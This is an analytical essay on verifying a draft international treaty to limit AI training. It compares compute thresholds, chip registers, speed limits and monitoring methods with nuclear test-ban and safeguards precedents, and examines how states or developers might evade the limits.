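Article XIII would let the inspectorate test legally trained models to find out what abilities a given amount of training now produces. This resembles the exchange of yield data from past tests that the 1974 protocol required for calibration. One good calibration of a test site lasts because the geology stays the same, but the inspectorate would have to repeat its tests for as long as training methods kept improving, as they now do every year.

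### A limit that loses its meaning

Scher and colleagues assume that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After t years, a fixed limit therefore buys what a larger amount would have bought at the start:

**equivalent FLOP = limit × 3^t**

If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP three years into the treaty would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began, well above the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by three each year. After about 4.2 years it would reach 10^22 FLOP, the bottom of the monitored band. The band would then have disappeared, and anyone with 16 undeclared H100s could exceed the limit in just over a week.

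The size limit for undeclared clusters would have to fall at the same rate as the training threshold. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. A high-end gaming card has roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so a single card would exceed the limit about a year later. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that the search for hidden facilities would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

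Applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests was also off by a factor of about three, but on-site measurements could correct that error permanently. With AI, a new threefold error would appear every year even if inspectors counted every operation perfectly.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. They measured how well models predicted text, which is narrower than dangerous capability, and did not cover gains from later training such as reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year.

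| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Basis | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years | Years until the limit must be 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Halving every 14 months | 5.9 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues' assumption | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 5.3 times | Halving every 5 months | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 |

Algorithmic efficiency may improve more slowly for the small runs that a treaty would still allow. In late 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Using small-scale experiments and published results, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attributed most of the remainder to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because it saves more compute in larger training runs. If they are right,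 a limit of 10^24 FLOP would weaken more slowly than the frontier figures suggest.

Algorithmic progress can also come in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate of threefold a year. Another such discovery would let a legal run of 10^24 FLOP match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP using earlier methods, more than the about 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's R1 model.

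Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the inspectorate's Director-General can lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would pose a security risk. Keeping it lower after that requires the Executive Council's approval. A member that had found a more efficient method, or had invested heavily in runs just below the old limit, would have a reason to veto the extension.

### What counts as training

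Under Article II, a training run is any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pre-training, in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, and fine-tuning, which adapts it afterwards. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the attempts. This compute should count because the attempts are part of the process that changes the parameters, but a final text would need to make that explicit.

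Synthetic data is harder to cover. A developer can generate text with an existing model and then train a new model on it. This is called distillation when the aim is to transfer the first model's abilities to a smaller one. Generating the text does not change any parameters, so it falls outside the definition of training.

The uncounted part can be the larger one. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and training takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them:

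**writing: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP**

**training: 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP**

The training run is below the limit, but the whole project uses 2.6 times the permitted FLOP. Compute used to train the larger model before the treaty, which may have exceeded 10^24 FLOP, does not count either. A treaty could count compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act do. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of finished models as well as training, and use is much more common.

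Instead of a wider count, Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved techniques. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list, and methods include ways of generating data. In the example, inspectors would see the synthetic text before training began and could refuse the run. Smaller runs are exempt, so a model with one billion parameters could train on about 1.7 trillion tokens without permission.

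Inference can also make a system more capable without further training. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work through a problem at length before they answer. The limits in Article IV do not cover this extra compute. Scher and colleagues accept the gap because they judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously advance the creation of superintelligence. They warn that the treaty would need controls on inference if the parties waited until models could do much of AI research themselves. Models have become considerably more capable since August 2025, so the argument for leaving inference uncontrolled is now weaker.

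### Splitting one run into many

A developer could also try to stay under the limit by splitting the training into several runs, because the draft contains no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. With 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed above, a run of just under 10^22 FLOP takes about 17 minutes. A developer could continue training an old model in 99 such runs over 28 hours and use almost 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the limit for existing models, with no run large enough to report. Inspectors might argue that the 99 runs were really one, but a numerical limit was supposed to prevent such disputes over interpretation.

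Nuclear negotiators dealt with a similar problem in the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. Engineering projects could use several charges fired almost together, and from a distance their seismic waves overlap. A state could have set off one explosion of 300 kilotons and described it as two of 150. The treaty therefore has three limits:

- No single explosion may exceed 150 kilotons.
- A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it.
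- No group may exceed 1,500 kilotons.

Explosions form a group if they are no more than five seconds apart and each is within 40 kilometres of another in the group. The 1990 protocol added a temporary network of seismic stations to count the explosions.

An AI treaty could copy this structure by letting related runs together exceed the limit only if inspectors had examined each one, and by capping the total for the series. But it would have to define a group differently, because explosions are separate events however close together they are, while a second training run on the same model starts from the parameters the first one produced. The compute from the two runs therefore adds up even if they are a year apart, and the treaty would have to count all the compute used to train a model over its whole history. California's 2025 law already does this for its own threshold by adding later fine-tuning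 and reinforcement learning to the original run. Inspectors would also need to know which model each run started from, and a developer could hide that by copying a model and renaming it.

The 1976 treaty is stricter about harmless purposes than the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its negotiators applied the same 150-kiloton limit to peaceful nuclear devices and weapons because both use essentially the same technology. The draft would let the inspectorate authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The data in those runs may be specialised enough to make them safe, but somebody would have to judge each case.

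### Restricting research

Better methods would make the limit meaningless even if training compute were counted perfectly. Article VIII therefore restricts research, which neither the 1974 nor the 1976 treaty does. It covers work that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and training methods that use scattered chips or are designed to evade Article IV. It also covers research on better AI chips and how to make them. The inspectorate would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

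The website's *Article VIII* is broader, restricting any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The narrower wording protects more of the harmless research, but officials have to judge what "materially" means, and they can later change which research is restricted.

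Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They consider the restrictions necessary because a treaty that limited only compute would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, which would make FLOP limits largely ineffective.

One objection is that governments would be suppressing ideas. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. Under it, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, based on a design its reporter had worked out largely from public sources.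 The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also cite the American restriction on exporting encryption, which lasted until 1996 but did not stop strong encryption software from spreading around the world in the early 1990s.

Critics can also object that a ban on ideas is impossible to verify. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer estimated that training its largest model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the level at which Article IV requires a report. Inspectors reading the code of medium-sized runs would have learned of the method only when somebody used it in a larger run.

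Scher and colleagues reply that the number of people who matter is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a centre founded in 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and governments could do the same for AI researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want legal and respectable careers. An unapproved method in a monitored run would also be evidence of forbidden research. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

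Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider it a smaller danger than superintelligence, which they think could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence to arrive soon if there is no treaty.

The restrictions would not have to work perfectly. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, the parties would have about 25 years before they had to lower the limit to 10^22 FLOP. If they only slowed progress to a threefold gain every two years, the limit would reach that level in about 8.4 years. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades.

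## How the published proposals join chip limits to training limits

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues limits training, and Articles V and VI provide for counting chips. Other proposals combine the two in different proportions. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early treaty that relied mostly on training limits. Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. A forum post of the same title, which introduced the draft, included a request for follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

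Much of that detail came in 2025. Andrea Miotti and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued that governments should "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people, and encourage AI tools instead. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) sets out a design for a "pause button", a set of hardware controls that would stop dangerous training runs before they finished.

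### The proposals side by side

The table compares these three plans with the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last column shows which nuclear arrangement each plan most resembles in form.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Limit on computing speed | Chip register | Production cap | Checks on use | Closest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Yes | No | Inspectors, licences, approval before training | Threshold test ban, with a capacity cap like that on Iran's centrifuges |
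| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Yes | No | Licences, approval before training, cryptographic proof of what was trained | As above |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, on one reading | No figure | Yes | Yes | Inspectors, chip licences that run out, identity checks on cloud customers | IAEA safeguards and controls on nuclear exports |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents, for undeclared clusters only | Yes | Optional | Inspectors, cameras, approval before training, repeats of declared work | IAEA safeguards and the threshold test ban |

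The figures for *A Narrow Path* and for Aguirre come from the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Both plans also set a lower threshold above which developers need a licence. For a training run, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in both plans. For hardware, *A Narrow Path* sets it at 10^17 FLOP/s and Aguirre's plan sets it at 10^18 FLOP/s.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison differs from Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper on two points. It lists 10^25 FLOP as the paper's ban, but the paper gives that number only as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals that bring closer scrutiny when a developer crosses them. The comparison also shows no register of chip locations for the paper, but the paper describes a central database that would track every high-performance chip from the factory by serial number, owner and declared use. All eight proposals in the comparison therefore include a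 register, which makes it the least disputed element in this literature.

Under the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, governments would adjust production quotas. The paper's non-nuclear models for this include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for making controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need, and OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Its nuclear models are for the register and the inspections, and include the IAEA and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate controls on nuclear exports.

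None of the plans combines a production cap with a numerical speed limit for all hardware. Either measure slows a violator down, but a production cap limits the world's stock of chips over several years, while a speed limit restricts what one operator can do in a given week.

### How a speed limit buys time

A limit on total FLOP and a limit on FLOP/s together fix the shortest time in which anyone who obeys the second could break the first:

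**shortest time = FLOP limit ÷ permitted FLOP/s**

At the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10^19 FLOP/s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so if it applied to the hardware behind a single training run, the same run would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Both times assume that the hardware always runs at full speed, and they would double at half speed.

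Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest hardware that needs no licence would take 3.2 years to complete the smallest training run that needs one, and about 320 years to complete the smallest banned run. Under Aguirre's plan, the fastest licence-free hardware would take 116 days and about 32 years.

Scher and colleagues apply the formula only to undeclared hardware. A banned run takes two years on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can go undeclared. The draft sets no standing speed limit for declared data centres, where a banned run takes much less time. The table again assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed.

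| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

An operator with 100,000 H100s could therefore break the ban within a few hours. The draft relies on on-site people and instruments to prevent this. Article VII requires continuous monitoring of declared sites, and the inspectorate may slow the chips or the links between them so that they can run finished models but cannot easily train new ones. If the inspectorate still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

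The 2015 Iran deal used the same arithmetic. Enriching uranium takes a known amount of separating work, and each centrifuge does a known amount in a year, so the number of centrifuges determines how quickly a country could enrich enough for a bomb. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium for ten years. The Obama administration estimated that, with the deal's other limits, this lengthened the time from two or three months to at least a year. The calculation also depended on the deal's 300-kilogram cap on low-enriched uranium, because more than half of the separating work needed to make bomb material from such uranium is already done.

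Models trained before a treaty would provide a similar head start in AI. Someone who continues training one of them starts with its abilities and needs only the additional compute. Scher and colleagues set a limit ten times lower for this kind of training, and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, whatever their size in FLOP. Without such rules, a speed limit calculated for training from scratch would leave less time than expected.

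Pooling causes a bigger problem. If the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to each cluster, it allows about 10,000 H100s per cluster at 16-bit precision, and a government could build a hundred such clusters. At full speed, one cluster would need about 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China would reach it in about ten days if they worked together. The limit therefore keeps such a run from finishing in less than 3.2 years only if clusters cannot share it.

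Developers are getting better at splitting a training run across distant chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind in which widely separated chips trained a model about as well as closely connected ones, with a hundredth of the communication that earlier methods needed. They conclude that limits on the links between chips may soon do little by themselves, and recommend them only alongside mechanisms that count total compute. Scher and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating chips that work on the same job as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

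Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe how to join the two limits inside the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip may perform a set number of operations, then slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. If a licence covered 10^20 FLOP, an H100 running at full speed would use it up in about 28 hours. One round of licences for 10,000 chips would allow 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would need a thousand rounds, and the licensing authority could refuse any of them. The limit would hold even if inspectors could not visit the site, as long as nobody forged a licence or disabled the counter.

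The counter records only how much computation a chip does, so an owner could claim that all of it was inference. A more ambitious design would put a second, tamper-proof processor beside each chip. That processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it, and the receipts would add up to the total used to train a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this design to take several years to develop. They think a firmware version of licensing could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced state could probably tamper with it.

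### Why 16 H100s

One reader of the draft by Scher and colleagues objected that its limit on undeclared clusters, 16 H100s, was far too low. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 16-bit precision and half speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match that. Because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing clusters of about 64 H100s. Even with training methods ten times as efficient as those behind the largest models, a cluster of that size would take about 50 years to match them.

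The calculation is correct, but it measures the cluster against a training run 500 times the size of the one the draft bans. Against the draft's own limit, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The two sides really disagree about the training limit, and the cluster size follows from it:

**largest undeclared cluster = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × required time)**

Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP in the same two years would take 16,000 H100s. A treaty with the limits in *A Narrow Path* could therefore leave much larger clusters alone.

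*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats the draft agreement's main reason for a low training limit, that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and adds that current models are already very capable. MIRI's researchers consider even 10^24 FLOP a gamble. They take little comfort from the safety record of larger runs, because the same number of FLOP will produce more capable models with later methods.

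Scher and colleagues say the figure not only spares hobbyists but also lets owners train small models without permission, while making it impractically slow to train a banned one. The definition also covers memory, at 1,280 gigabytes (the total on 16 H100s), to make it harder to spread a prohibited run over many small sites.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to 8. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day, those of 100 by the hundredth, and those of 16 not until the second year.

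That timetable weakens the link between the chip limit and the training limit. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s needs 117 days to complete a banned run, and governments would finish registering clusters of that size on about day 100. A violator who started on the first day would then have to stay hidden for only 17 more days. With 16 H100s, the run and the registration would each take about two years, so registration might finish just too late. The low limit makes sense if the parties believe that a run of 10^24 FLOP is close to dangerous, but it requires them to do the hardest part of the search.

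### Chip limits without training limits

If a treaty registered every chip and capped production but had no rule about use, an operator could truthfully declare 100,000 H100s, show them to inspectors whenever asked, and between visits use them to train a model that a training limit would prohibit. The inspectors would find no chips missing. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, those chips would reach even the 10^27 FLOP threshold in *A Narrow Path* in about 117 days.

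A chip limit could replace a training limit only if it were extremely low. To make a training run of 10^24 FLOP take at least ten years, a treaty would have to limit each party to three H100s. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be about 3,200, still far fewer than one large data centre holds.

Scher and colleagues consider a version of this in which the parties destroy existing chips and shut down the supply chain. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough hardware for a violation, giving the others plenty of time to react. They reject it because the world would lose every use of AI chips, including the safe ones, and because they think inspectors can verify how declared chips are used. If inspectors can't, the case for keeping the chips becomes much weaker.

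### Training limits without chip limits

A treaty that limited only training would ban runs above a threshold but would not cover hardware. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests worked roughly like this, since neither superpower had to list its warheads. But seismometers could detect nuclear tests without such a list. Nothing equivalent exists for training runs, so inspectors would need to know which buildings to enter.

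Laws in California and the European Union impose duties on developers who train models above a FLOP threshold, without requiring chips to be registered. They can do so because developers who can be taken to court have reasons to report honestly, and employees can expose those who don't. A government that trained a prohibited model in secret would control both the court and the employees.

Chips would still have to be found even if software on them could report their activity. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install the reporting firmware. They also argue that voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

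A treaty could also register only new chips, on the theory that they will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system. About 390 H100s can complete a banned run in 30 days, and they could still do so as they became a smaller fraction of the world's stock.

Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar point by comparing hardware controls, tracking of chips and users, and law to the three legs of a tripod. Tracking amounts to voluntary disclosure unless the law requires it, and the law cannot be enforced without tracking. The comparison overstates how equally the three matter. Inspectors cannot check how chips are used without knowing where they are, but knowing where they are has some value even when checks on use fail, because the parties can then cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown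 as the last resort for keeping declared sites under control, since an operator can switch off every chip in a building from one point.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts. Declared chips must not do prohibited work, new chips must go to declared sites, and inspectors must find the old chips that nobody declared. A training limit defines what the first part must prevent, and the other two ensure that the first covers every chip that matters. The two authors find that most proposals concentrate on the first part. Of the four plans compared here, only the one by Scher and colleagues requires owners to move their chips into monitored buildings, and only that plan protects whistleblowers.

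### Declaring runs without limiting them

Daley's 2026 model requires much less. Parties only have to declare large training runs, so the model includes no ban, cap on chips or minimum time to protect.

The United States briefly had a domestic rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The two thresholds were not meant to work together, and they would have done so poorly, because a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days.

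A nuclear precedent for declaring AI training runs is the 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement reduces the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but it does not limit launches. Each side can check the notices against its own radar and satellite data. Radar would not detect an undeclared training run, so a declaration rule for AI would give governments more information about honest parties than about dishonest ones.

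A declaration rule would also give parties less reason to be dishonest than a ban would, because a developer could admit to a large run without having to give it up. The only remaining reason to hide the run would be whatever the developer gains from secrecy. Declarations can be useful even before anyone has agreed on a limit, because they give governments a record of how large runs are and how fast they are growing.

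Scher and colleagues propose a similar stage on the way to their treaty. After a first stage of joint statements and early research on verification, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. Once a year they would also confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of their data centres. Limits would come in the third stage. The yearly disclosure would give each side part of a chip register before it agreed to any limits, so a declaration rule covering hardware as well as training runs would make a later ban easier to check.

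### What the drafts take from other treaties

These plans also draw on sources other than material accounting and the test bans. Scher and colleagues take several provisions from the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which required the United States and the Soviet Union to each give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Its parties exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. They also had to keep long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused the two kinds of rocket. In their draft, Scher and colleagues likewise ask governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, though they acknowledge that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

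START also required each side to share almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, together with any equipment and format descriptions needed to read them. This is arguably a better model for watching a training run than nuclear material accounting or test-ban monitoring, because the data came from the tested machine while it was working. A seismometer measures a test from outside, and an IAEA inspector measures material at rest. A data centre could similarly hand over records of what its chips did, and the draft would let inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Each superpower could also watch the other's missile in flight, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack.

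The draft models its inspections of suspicious sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. Under the draft, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime, and a country could receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The United States first sought about the same number in the Soviet Union during the test-ban talks.

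The AI draft requires consensus in its Executive Council to approve an inspection, whereas a chemical-weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council vote to stop it. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own data centres, which are the ones the other would most want to see. Each side could still use its own satellites and spies, and the draft forbids interference with them, in language taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

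Scher and colleagues propose stricter withdrawal terms than any precedent they could find. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, while their draft AI agreement requires 12 months, during which the departing state must surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently inoperable. Otherwise, a state that left with 100,000 working H100s could complete a previously banned training run in 2.8 hours. Because a departing government might refuse to give up its chips, Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options for parties worried about this, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or keeping important data centres in third countries.

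## Why counting general-purpose chips does not show how they are used

When an IAEA inspector finds a sealed can of plutonium where the operator declared it and confirms what is inside, the inspector knows that this plutonium has not been stolen and is not in a bomb. To build a bomb, a state would have to take the plutonium out of the can, turn it into metal and shape it. If the store held uranium fuel for a power station, the state would also have to send the uranium through an enrichment plant. In either case, the material would be missing or the inspector's instruments would give a different reading.

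Nuclear accounts therefore record where material is, but inspectors can use them to infer how it is used. A chip register does not support the same inference about chips. A chip can do banned training in its declared rack. The training does not use up the chip or change its weight, serial number or speed, and the next job overwrites its memory. Between two monthly counts, 100,000 declared H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed could complete about 250 training runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

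### Chips have no enrichment level

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90%. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so inspectors can hold a detector against a container and measure roughly how enriched the contents are. The enrichment level is a property of the material, and a state can raise it only by putting the uranium through an enrichment plant.

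No physical property separates a chip for training from a chip for inference. A few companies make chips mainly for inference, but most existing chips suit both jobs. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model that benefits society takes the same hardware as training one for criminals, and that the two runs differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compared chips to nuclear centrifuges, which can also serve beneficial or harmful purposes.

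### Between missiles and biotechnology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control by treaty than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary economic life. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and when integration is high, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to weapons.

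An article in War on the Rocks draws on earlier work to place AI between two extremes. Missiles in silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian equivalent, so a rival can count them by satellite. Biotechnology is at the other extreme. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it is often in a plant full of trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, which the article attributes partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

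A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide, like a missile silo, because it needs a great deal of electricity, cooling and networking. But finding the cluster does not show inspectors how it is used. In that respect it is closer to a fermenter, since the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

A treaty can be easier to verify depending on what it limits. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to separate uses that look the same from outside. Article IV of the draft instead limits the size of training runs, and training differs physically from inference. This makes chips somewhat more distinguishable than fermenters, but it does not make them any less integrated.

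### What Article VII offers in place of a count

Article VII requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. The draft lists possible methods, which the inspectorate can choose from and update.

| Method | What inspectors can observe | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, with samples rerun | Whether reported work gives the reported result | Work that nobody reported |
| Power and heat measurements | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | The data, the purpose and often the size of a run |
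| Network measurements | Traffic between chips | Work inside a single server |
| Slower links between chips | Whether the limits are in place | Training that needs little communication |
| Mechanisms inside the chip | Potentially the code and data themselves | Everything, if the owner breaks the chip's security |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | People, cables, seals and equipment | The computation |
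| Switching chips off | Whether the chips have power | Very little, but all legitimate use stops |

Military and intelligence data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors than other sites. Scher and colleagues include this exception to make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but concede that other members may think it unfair. These are also the sites where a government could most easily justify keeping visitors out.

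Baker and colleagues sort similar methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chip, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if states built it fully, could verify compliance on its own.

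Nobody has yet built the technical layers to that standard, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until research makes substantial progress. States could set up the whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues had in mind large projects that take a sizeable team, but a handful of engineers could probably run the 390 chips that would reach the draft's limit in 30 days.

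The simplest methods are the most common in the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Seven would put inspectors on site, four would measure chip activity from outside the chip, and three would rerun declared work.

### Rerunning declared work

Rerunning training to verify it goes back to Shavit's 2023 plan. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. The inspectors and the developer would then check together that repeating the training as described produces that snapshot. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over hashes, short codes that identify a file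 without revealing its contents.

Training leaves nothing on a chip that an inspector could weigh or sample, so under the plan the firmware would create a record for inspectors to find.

Scher and colleagues propose rerunning samples of any declared work, not just training. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If a site with 100,000 H100s divides a month's work into 100,000 equal pieces, and the operator makes 390 false declarations to hide a banned run, inspectors again need about 765 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. But each check now means repeating a month of one chip's work, so the checks would occupy 765 trusted H100s for the month. To cover all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, at sites of this size, inspectors would need about 155,000 trusted H100s.

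A rerun may not exactly match the original results even when nobody has cheated, because AI chips can produce slightly different numbers when they repeat a job. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a cheater could try to stay within that limit. Baker and colleagues list recognising code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

A rerun also reveals nothing about work that the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues would look for that with a balance:

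**undeclared work = total work estimated from sensors − declared work confirmed by reruns**

This is the closest equivalent in chip-use verification to material unaccounted for (MUF), and it has the same weakness, which is that measurement error in a large plant can hide a violation. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a month, so a banned run would be only 0.39% of the total. To detect it 95% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.12%. The IAEA expects 0.2% from enrichment plants, the most accurate of the bulk plants. Estimates of FLOP from electricity use are unlikely to be that accurate, because a chip also draws power while it waits for data.

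At a site with 1,000 H100s, the same run would be 39% of a month's work and much harder to hide. The draft gathers chips into large sites to make them easier to count and guard, but doing so makes this balance less sensitive.

Researchers have begun to work out how tight such a balance can be. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a given power record allows. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that this limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can rerun the declared work.

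### Recognising training from outside

Inspectors could also check whether a chip is doing training or inference. During training, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Inference needs only the first of these steps. Four studies in 2026 tested whether instruments can detect the difference.

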